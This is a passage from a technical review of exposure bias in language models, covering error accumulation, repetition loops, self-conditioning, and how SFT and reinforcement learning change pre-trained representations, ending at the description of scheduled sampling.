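They also give a theoretical reason to expect a small effect. In their example, half the sequences in the data begin with A and half with B, but the model begins 90% of its sequences with A. Its next prediction is perfect after B and off by 0.4 after A. The average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on gold prefixes and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on model prefixes, which is 80% higher. Maximum likelihood is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B has probably trained on more sequences that begin with B, so it should also begin more of its own sequences with B. This argument is reasonable for prefixes that are common in the data, but it does not cover a prefix like "Council approves", which the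 data for such an article never contains.

### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues measured how the loss builds up when a model writes several hundred tokens. Their benchmark is $l\epsilon$, the loss over $l$ tokens if the model did as well on its own prefixes as on gold ones. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the actual loss on model prefixes exceeds it:

$$\text{excess} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{gen}} - l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}$$

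For example, if a model loses 0.5 nats per token on gold prefixes, the benchmark for 100 tokens is 50 nats. If it loses 70 nats over those 100 tokens on its own prefixes, the excess is 40%.

Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for the expert. They tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, by giving it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from the same collection and having it continue them up to a length of 512 tokens. They repeated this with six decoding methods and also measured how often the output repeated sequences of four tokens.

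| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repetition score (human text: 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with 5 candidates | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens that together hold 94% of the probability | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35.4% | 0.17 |
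| Sampling from a flattened distribution (temperature 1.2) | 24.8% | 0.16 |

The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total loss grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic, which fits the shape of the curve, but the loss stayed below $T^2\epsilon$. A loss of $T^2\epsilon$ at 512 tokens would be an excess of 51,100%.

They also confirmed that perplexity is a poor guide to how well a model continues its own prefixes. The logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on gold prefixes (0.9997), but only moderately with the loss per token on model prefixes (0.40). This fits the earlier point that models with the same training loss can recover at very different rates.

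Of the six figures, the 39% for plain sampling is the most informative about training, because only plain sampling draws from the distribution the model has learned. Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text, which can be strange even if the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which almost never happens. The 61% for greedy decoding therefore reflects the effects of both training and the search.

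Arora and colleagues take the table as evidence that accumulated error harms quality, since decoding methods with less excess error also produce less repetitive text. But the decoding method directly affects both, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. Low repetition is also only one part of quality. Arora and colleagues judged the text sampled at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, but their example of it describes General Grant's arrest at "the Battle of Camp Amish", which never happened.

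The expert is the weakest part of the design. It is also a GPT-2 trained by teacher forcing, so its predictions are not guaranteed to be good after a prefix that no person would write. If the tested model starts repeating itself and the expert would continue the repetition too, the measured error is small. If the expert's own predictions after an odd prefix are strange, the metric counts the difference as the tested model's error.

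### Why the two estimates differ

The second metric of He and colleagues and the excess error of Arora and colleagues are nearly the same quantity. Both compare a model's distance from an expert on prefixes the model generated with its distance on gold prefixes, the first at a single position and the second summed over all positions so far. Yet He and colleagues found an increase of at most 3%, while Arora and colleagues found 39% with plain sampling.

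Length explains some of this difference. If the excess grows in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5% at 60 tokens, which is not far from what He and colleagues found. Such slow growth would also have been hard to see over the short range they tested.

The choice of distance measure also matters. He et al. used bounded measures, which limit how much a single terrible prediction can contribute. Arora et al. used an unbounded log ratio, so a few such predictions can dominate the average.

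The experiments also differed in how the model was related to its expert. The 4-layer model was trained on text from its expert. The GPT-2 model tested was apparently the released version, while its expert had been trained further on Wikipedia, so the measured error includes the difference between general web text and Wikipedia. Neither experiment used a model fine-tuned on reference outputs for a task, which is the case that matters most for SFT. Their results are compatible with an effect that is very small for a paragraph of sampled text and becomes noticeable over several hundred tokens.

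### Repetitive loops

With greedy decoding, GPT-2 often falls into a loop, as when it repeatedly described a computer game as "a game that was a bit of a hit". Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, found loops in about 93% of greedy continuations from 50-token prompts, but in fewer than 1% of sampled ones.

They reasoned that exposure bias can cause a loop only if the text before the loop already contains mistakes and those mistakes put the model in an unfamiliar internal state. To test the first condition, they cut off 50 generated passages just before the loop and compared each with the real continuation of the same prompt. They correctly identified the model's passage in 78% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

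For the second condition, they counted how many hidden states from real text lay close to each hidden state from generated text. With greedy decoding, this number fell quickly as the text got longer, and it was below the figure for real text about ten tokens before the repetition began. With sampling, it stayed only slightly below the figure for real text, which agrees with the small effects He and colleagues found in sampled text.

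Chiang and Chen also tested what keeps a loop going. They placed a real sentence after the opening of an unrelated article and measured how much GPT-2's continuation overlapped with that sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.15 when the sentence appeared once, 0.33 when it appeared twice and 0.49 for three times. For sentences from GPT-2's own loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so the chance of recovery falls the longer the loop lasts. The calculation in the previous section assumed a constant chance of recovery, so it would be too optimistic here.

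They conclude that exposure bias is likely to be part of the cause. This caution is appropriate, because their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A competing explanation is that the model might be predicting correctly from a bad prefix, rather than predicting badly because the prefix is unfamiliar. A sentence that has already appeared three times in a row, as in a song's chorus, quite often appears a fourth time, and a good model should predict that.

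### Generalisation and unfamiliar inputs

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem. Since a flexible enough model can match its training data under teacher forcing, later errors must come from a failure to generalise to new sequences. Test likelihood does not fully reveal this failure because it depends only on the probability of the test sentences. It is the same whether the model assigns the remaining probability to other good sentences or to gibberish. Schmidt therefore defines exposure bias as a lack of generalisation by some measure other than likelihood, a measure that most papers do not state.

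This explains why test loss has been a poor guide to whether remedies work. In Schmidt's experiments with a small recurrent network, three remedies lowered the average test loss per sentence from 53.0 to about 52.9. An ordinary regulariser might easily produce the same reduction, and the reduction is not evidence that the model has become better at continuing its own text.

Generalising to unseen reference text is different from generalising to the model's own output. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models complete sentences from the training set and from a test set. As the prefixes got longer, quality fell on both sets, but more on the test set, and they interpreted this as exposure bias. According to He and colleagues, however, it is an ordinary generalisation gap, because the prefixes in both sets come from reference text.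 More reference data would narrow that gap, but would not necessarily contain the model's own mistakes.

Schmidt also expects the prefix to matter less in tasks like translation, because the source text constrains what the model can write. This is plausible as long as the source resembles the training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied sources that don't in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on IT manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. German speakers then counted hallucinations, defined as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

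Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of translations of medical text and 33% to 35% of translations of other text. For example, a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning on medicine packaging.

To find out why, Wang and Sennrich took each unfamiliar German sentence and compared the probabilities that the model gave to successive tokens of the correct translation and of a random English sentence of the same length from the medical data. The model clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable. So once the model has written "Do not", the German source does little to prevent it from continuing with a warning about machines. On medical sources, the pattern for later tokens was similar, but the model preferred the correct translation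 much more strongly at the start, so it seldom began a hallucination.

They then continued training with minimum risk training, which scores translations sampled from the model. The share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% in one pair of models and from 33% to 26% in another. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points on unfamiliar text but barely changed on the familiar medical text, so testing only on familiar text would have missed the improvement.

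Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence of harm to the output, but less direct evidence about the cause. Minimum risk training changes the prefixes and also replaces the loss on single tokens with a score for whole translations, so either change could account for the improvement. At least three quarters of the hallucinations remained after this training. Without it, one of the models hallucinated in 27% of cases with greedy decoding and in 39% with a beam of 50. A wider search finds translations that are more probable under the model, so the model must have given some hallucinations a higher probability than the acceptable translations. A single unlucky token that leads the output astray would not fully explain this.

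### Self-conditioning in long tasks

The models in these experiments are small and old. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests much larger models on a task whose steps are trivial and require no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model must add its number to a running total and reply with the result.

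When they answered without reasoning first, almost all of the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then. The models had no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers over many turns when they did only one of the two. Most of the difficulty came from updating the running total.

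The accuracy of single turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline is not just an early mistake carried into later totals. It could be caused by the growing length of the conversation or by the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, many models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning.

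Larger models were much more accurate on long tasks. With a correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But they still got worse when the history contained errors, and this self-conditioning seemed, if anything, to increase with size. That would be expected if a model infers from its context what kind of text it is writing. After 50 wrong sums, another wrong sum is a sensible prediction, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. Loops in GPT-2 may have a similar cause. If this explanation is right, better prediction will not remove the problem, because next-token training rewards this behavior.

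Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors, at least in this task. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of only wrong answers as with a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also seemed to work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

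Other results fit the second explanation. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped a model that did not reason, but this works only because the task never requires anything older than the last total. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results and used up the context faster.

Reasoning also made long tasks feasible in a single answer. In 2025, GPT-5 could correctly add 2,176 numbers at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent and it never corrected any, this would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers without reasoning.

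The experiment with artificial histories measures sensitivity to bad prefixes, as He and colleagues did with shuffled prefixes, but its errors are far more realistic. It does not show how often a model would produce such a history. To address this, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The analysis also has no comparison with corrected histories, so some of these agents might have failed anyway.

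### Mistakes that persist without multiplying

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a later experiment that tracked separate parts of each answer. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, was given a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a counter that goes up by one, then copy a code and add two numbers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context, whether right or wrong.

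The parts failed in different ways, which a single score for each answer would not have shown. The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. The error rate for sums and codes stayed near 0.4% per step. The error rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

Serval then changed one line in the model's history at about step 100 to make the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it when the researcher checked about 20 steps later, so the chance of recovery in the earlier calculation was practically zero. The mistake did not lead to new ones, however, because the model kept adding one correctly. Sinha and colleagues judge each update separately, so they would count those later steps as correct, but all of them would be wrong for a user who needed the true count. When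 each message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

Text unrelated to the model's mistakes can also cause failures. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong at some point in all 20 runs. The model did not write these blocks, so the first error in each run was not a response to a wrong count in its history. A researcher who only measured falling accuracy over a long conversation could easily mistake this for exposure bias.

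To see whether earlier mistakes explained the late rise in duplicate errors, Serval looked only at steps the model had reached without making a mistake of any kind. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half to 5 in 385 in the second. A repeat on another machine gave 2 in 2,612 and 5 in 414. With so few errors this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the decline in long tasks would remain even if the model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

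## How fine-tuning changes pre-trained representations

Aghajanyan and colleagues also describe representational collapse as the wide range of information in pre-trained vectors shrinking to the smaller set needed for the immediate task. Their example of an added constant showed that the distance the vectors move is a poor measure of this loss.

### Why distance is a poor measure

Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers. The first is 10 for politics and −10 for sport, and the second is 1 if the text is sarcastic and −1 if it is sincere. If fine-tuning adds 50 to the first number, every vector moves by 50 units, but a linear probe with an adjusted threshold can still recover both properties. If fine-tuning instead sets the second number to zero, every vector moves by only 1 unit, but no probe can then detect sarcasm.

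Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, add rotation and scaling to the list of harmless changes. More generally, suppose fine-tuning turns each vector $h$ into $Ah + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant. A probe that computed $w \cdot h + b$ from the old vectors then has an exact counterpart for the new ones:

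$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w \qquad b' = b - w' \cdot c$$

Both probes give the same output for every text. In practice, if $A$ shrinks some direction nearly to zero, a probe with limited training data may fail to find it, so a severe distortion can do harm even when it is reversible.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also considered estimating the mutual information between the vectors and the labels of many tasks, which would have directly measured what they wanted. They rejected this because such estimates are known to be unreliable in high dimensions.

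### Three probing experiments

In the first experiment, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. They then trained a linear probe on the model's vectors for each of six other tasks from GLUE, a collection of sentence classification tasks. On every task, the probe did worse after standard fine-tuning than after any of the regularised methods. The best results always came from R3F or R4F, two of their own regularisers, which penalise changes in the model's predictions when a little random noise is added to the input vectors.

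The second experiment fine-tuned one model on SST-2, then on QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). After each task, a new probe tested how well the model's vectors still supported SST-2. The probe's accuracy fell under standard fine-tuning but varied much less under the new regularisers.

In the third experiment, the model trained on the same four tasks in sequence three times, and after each task a probe tested its vectors on the next one. Scores should rise from one cycle to the next, because after the first cycle the model has already trained fully on each task. The experiment measures how much of that training the vectors retain, and they retained clearly more with R4F than with standard fine-tuning.

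These results support the claim that some ways of fine-tuning produce more useful vectors than others. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning degrades the vectors, because showing that requires a comparison with the model before fine-tuning. The first experiment compares fine-tuning methods with one another, not with the pre-trained RoBERTa. The other two mostly probe tasks on which the model has already been fine-tuned, so a falling score may mean that the model lost something it learned in fine-tuning rather than in pre-training.

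Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the first experiment on a larger scale with BERT-large, another encoder. They fine-tuned it on each of eight tasks in turn and probed it on twelve others.

| Fine-tuning method | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 |
| R3F | 38.5 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 43.2 |
| Top layers reset to random values beforehand | 44.0 |
| REPINA, which keeps the new vectors close to the old | 48.1 |
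| REPINA, which lets a small network map the new vectors to the old | 47.1 |

R3F scored below standard fine-tuning for five of the eight starting tasks, which contradicts the earlier result. In both papers, the newly proposed method scored best. Razdaibiedina and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods in their main experiments, which may have put R3F at a disadvantage. It seems fairly safe to conclude that regularisation can preserve useful vectors, but not to rank the regularisers.

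Resetting the layers destroys whatever they learned in pre-training, yet the final vectors then did better on the probes than those from standard fine-tuning. This is possibly because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a layer with small random weights lets much of that vector through. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers often hold more useful vectors than the last one. A good probe score at the top of the network therefore does not prove that the top layers kept what they had learned.

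None of this is strong direct evidence about generators. A probe could show that a summariser's vectors still encode sarcasm, but not that the model can still write sarcastically. SFT may also discard less information than fine-tuning for classification, because a binary label such as "positive" requires at most one bit of information about a sentence, while predicting the next word of a summary depends on much more of the text.

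### How a new output layer distorts good features

Classification differs from generation in another way. The classifier needs a new output layer, which usually starts from random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can damage the layers below. Their argument already works in a model with two inputs and one feature:

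$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

The bracket is the feature learned in pre-training, and $v$ is the output weight. Suppose the true answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and pre-training has found $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The feature is then perfect, and the model only needs $v = 1$. Suppose also that every fine-tuning input is $x = (1, 0)$, with the answer 1, and that $v$ is randomly initialized to 2.

The first prediction is 2, so the error $e$ is 1. For a squared loss, the gradients are

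$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2e\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2) = 2 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2ev\,(x_1, x_2) = (4, 0)$$

The feature gets a larger gradient than the output weight, even though only the output weight is wrong. The feature's gradient is proportional to both the error and the output weight, and a badly chosen $v$ can make both large. The gradient for $b_2$ is zero because $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. Training therefore lowers $b_1$ and leaves $b_2$ unchanged.

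If the steps are very small, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ fall at the same rate, so their difference stays at 3. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, which happens at $v \approx 1.82$ and $b_1 \approx 0.55$. The model now fits its training data perfectly, but for the unseen input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 1.82 instead of 1. This error occurs because the output weight $v$ was adjusted to fit the distorted part of the feature, while this input uses the part that never changed.

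It helps to freeze the feature and train the output weight $v$ first. The weight then moves from 2 to 1, which makes the predictions for both inputs correct, so full fine-tuning starts with no error and changes nothing. A lower learning rate would not help, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Stopping early would not help either, because the prediction for $(0, 1)$ equals $v$, which starts at 2 and never falls below 1.82 under full fine-tuning alone.

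Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks when the training data don't cover some input directions. If the pre-trained features are perfect, fine-tuning the whole network from a random output layer produces some error outside the covered directions throughout training, while training only the output layer ends with no error there. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning fits the training distribution better because it can correct them.

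They tested the theory on images, for example by training networks on sketches of objects and evaluating them on photographs and paintings of the same kinds of object.

| What training updates | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when the stopping point was chosen using the shifted test data, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. With a weaker pre-trained network, full fine-tuning did better on the shifted images of one dataset, at 71% compared with 66%. The theory also predicts this result, since there is less to gain from preserving poor features.

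The accuracy results fit the theory better than the direct measurements of the features do. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, whereas in the linear model, features outside the training directions do not move at all. Training the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001. The vectors therefore changed much less, but distances do not measure how much information either method destroyed.

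### What carries over to generators

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the analysis to transformers. They assume that training changes the weights little enough for a linear approximation to hold. The feature vector of an input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^{\top} \delta_i$$

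Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $V_0$ is the output layer at the start. The vector $\delta_i$ is the initial prediction error on training example $i$, computed as the one-hot label minus the predicted probabilities. $\Theta$ describes how strongly an update on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. Training the output layer first makes $\delta_i$ smaller, but it also makes the output weights larger, so a small change in the features is enough to change the predictions a lot. Their experiments on text classification support the analysis.

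In a generator, $V_0$ comes from pre-training and already fits the features, so Kumar and colleagues' first cause, an arbitrary output layer, is absent, and their remedy is largely in place before fine-tuning begins. But the errors $\delta_i$ are still not zero. For example, when the library summariser gives the correct word, "rejects", a probability of 0.3 and "approves" 0.5, its errors for those two words are 0.7 and −0.5.

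Even a model with exactly correct probabilities would have such errors on single tokens, but they would average out over many references. They do not average out when the references differ systematically from the model's predictions, for instance because a person or another model wrote them in a different style. This is one reason to expect training on a model's own outputs to disturb its features less than training on references from other sources.

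Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning changes a model's features less when it starts with a pre-trained output layer. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions so that the model could answer with its existing vocabulary. Training then often behaved almost as if the model were linear around its starting point, as one would expect if the features changed little. However, they focused on tasks with very few training examples, and SFT typically uses far more.

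The other half of the mechanism applies unchanged to generators. A set of news summaries covers little of what the model knows, and training on it can adjust later layers to vectors that have changed for news but not for computer code. Training the output layer alone first is not an obvious solution, because it would change the output vectors of rare tokens, where *A Deafening Silence* found forgetting concentrated.

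### Effective rank and CKA

Probes require labelled data for every property they test. Researchers who study large generators often use two measures that need no labels, only the hidden vectors for a fixed set of texts.

Effective rank estimates how many directions the vectors make real use of. One subtracts the average vector, finds the perpendicular directions along which the rest vary most, and computes the share $p_i$ of the total variance that lies along each. Then

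$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Three equal shares give an effective rank of 3, while shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.12. Some papers divide the result by the number of dimensions or skip the subtraction, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models, here the one before fine-tuning and the one after. For each model, a matrix $K$ lists the inner product of every pair of centred vectors, which says how similar the model makes each pair of texts. CKA measures the agreement between the two matrices:

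$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^{\text{before}}_{ij} K^{\text{after}}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^{\text{before}}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^{\text{after}}_{ij})^2}}$$

This measure equals 1 if the pattern of similarities among the vectors is the same before and after fine-tuning. It stays at 1 if fine-tuning only adds a constant to all the vectors, rotates them together or scales them equally, even though these changes can put a large distance between the original and fine-tuned vectors.

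But CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. In the example with politics, sport and sarcasm, setting the second number to zero destroys all information about sarcasm. If the four kinds of text are equally common, CKA is still 0.99995, and effective rank falls only from 1.06 to 1. Both measures can therefore stay almost the same when a property that accounts for little of the variance is damaged.

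Geometric measures and probes can also lead to different conclusions about real models. Razdaibiedina and colleagues measured the diversity of fine-tuned vectors by the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of a matrix like $K$. The version of REPINA with the small network scored 91 on this measure and 47.1 on the probes, while standard fine-tuning scored 92 and 39.4. Unlike effective rank, this measure has the flaw that it rises when all vectors simply get longer.

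### Narrow cones and neural collapse

Representational collapse is different from "representation degeneration", which Gao and colleagues described in 2019. In representation degeneration, a language model's token embeddings (the fixed vectors of its vocabulary entries) all come to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. One likely cause is that every training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all others, so almost every update to a rare token's output vector pushes it away from the current hidden vectors. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

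Degeneration is mainly a problem of training from scratch. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that BART's embeddings kept their shape during fine-tuning. Degeneration can be serious in the pre-training of small models. According to *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), it is strong in their output layers and appears at about the time their performance stops improving.

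Hidden vectors can lie in a narrow cone without losing information. In the earlier example, adding 50 to the first number of each vector makes all four point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.998 for every pair, but a probe can still recover both properties.

Neural collapse occurs when a classifier trains for long enough that the vectors of all examples in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (2023) found a milder form of this clustering in BERT, where the vectors of each class lie in a narrow cone. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of language models and found that neural collapse increased with model size and training, and was associated with better generalisation even among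 models of the same size.

Neural collapse tends to accompany success in pre-training, but in fine-tuning on a narrow task it could amount to representational collapse. For example, if a sentiment classifier gave every positive film review exactly the same vector, no probe could recover the film's genre from that vector.

### How much SFT changes recent language models

Ordinary SFT changes most layers very little, as measured by CKA. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. Effective rank varied across layers in nearly the same way in the base and SFT models, so SFT caused no general loss of dimensions.

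They conclude that new information overwrites old features mainly in the top layers, where they think most forgetting occurs. The measurements show that the top layers change most, but not that this change destroys anything useful. A CKA of 0.98 also does not guarantee that the lower layers lost nothing.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for changes that such summaries might miss. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model that Google had already instruction-tuned, separately on four tasks, including school mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between a token's vectors before and after training never fell below 0.96. He then passed the same vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.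 After training on 2,000 examples of MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of these feature lists at layer 22 was only 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509.)

Here the problem with distance is reversed, and a small movement may hide a substantial change. A high cosine is also weaker evidence of stability if the model's vectors lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have similar directions. Still, the autoencoder probably exaggerates the change. It counts a feature as absent if its strength falls below a threshold, so a slight shift can switch many features on or off. Chopra did not test how far the similarity would fall after random changes of the same size.

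Chopra also reports that code-related features were the largest group among those disrupted at layer 22 by training on mathematics and on MultiNLI, neither of which involves code. Fine-tuning may therefore disrupt features unrelated to its task, but the counts are small (5 of 20 features for mathematics and 4 of 10 for MultiNLI), and another language model assigned the labels.

### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

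In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems using either SFT or reinforcement learning. For SFT, they used correct solutions from a larger model, with or without its long reasoning. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on mathematics and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

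| Model | Mathematics score | Non-reasoning score | Latent shift, mathematics | Latent shift, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 45.7 | | |
| SFT with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| SFT without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

SFT improved performance on mathematics but greatly worsened it on the other tasks, whereas reinforcement learning improved both. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method shifts the model's internal representations. To measure the shift, they projected the hidden vectors at each layer onto two principal directions, averaged the results over inputs and layers, and computed the distance between the averages before and after training.

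This is a distance between average positions, so an added constant can change it without any loss. It also doesn't explain the scores. On non-reasoning inputs, SFT with long reasoning shifted the model about as much as reinforcement learning did (38.2 and 36.9), but its score was less than half as high. SFT without long reasoning shifted the model three times as far but did less damage.

The scores are evidence of forgetting, which can happen without collapse. One of the tests, HaluEval, consists of yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains false information, so guessing should score about 50%. The model trained on long reasoning scored 2.3%, which suggests that many of its answers were not in the expected form. When asked for a resignation email, it was also far more likely than the base model to use words like "Hmm" and "Wait". A model that has learned the wrong habits for a task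 may still have all the information the task requires. One could test this by training new probes on the model's frozen vectors. If they do as well as probes on the base model, the model has forgotten how to do the task without its representations collapsing.

Better measures support the claim that reinforcement learning changes representations less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models with similar accuracy on the new task, so that any difference would not simply reflect how much each had learned. It measured similarity to the base model with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that considers only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94, while SFT models diverged substantially. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found the same pattern in dictionary features of two Qwen models. SFT added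 many features that the base model lacked and dropped many that it had, while reinforcement learning added and dropped few.

It is still unclear whether SFT changes which texts the model treats as similar or only stretches the existing distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes ranking all the distances between texts in the base model and in each fine-tuned model, then comparing the rankings. If the SFT model's ranking still differed more from the base model's than the reinforcement learning model's did, SFT would have changed the order of the distances and not only their scale.

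*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured a version of effective rank in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through successive stages of training. The rank rose steadily during SFT and fell steadily during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The task scores suggest that SFT is the more harmful method, so a falling effective rank does not seem to be a reliable sign of collapse.

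*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* reports that over four successive rounds of SFT, normalised effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the score after brief training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. These figures are weak evidence because the main table gives single values for one model family, without uncertainty intervals.

The weights show no sign of a general flattening either. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after various kinds of post-training and found that SFT and reinforcement learning both left the singular values, which determine how strongly each matrix stretches different directions, almost unchanged. If SFT destroys information, it probably does so by changing which directions the model uses, which a count of dimensions can easily miss.

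## Scheduled sampling: replacing reference tokens with the model's own

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to help models that write badly because they have never trained on their own prefixes. It replaces some of the reference tokens in each training prefix with tokens that the model predicts. This takes little extra compute and often raises translation scores by about half a BLEU point. But the objective is flawed because a model that minimises it perfectly can produce outputs that never occur in the data.

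### The algorithm

Training works through each reference from left to right and repeats two steps at every position:

1. The model predicts the next token from the input and the current prefix. The loss is the negative log probability of the reference token.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, the training code adds the reference token to the prefix. Otherwise it adds the model's own prediction, which can be the most probable token or a random draw.

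If $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the resulting mixed prefix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

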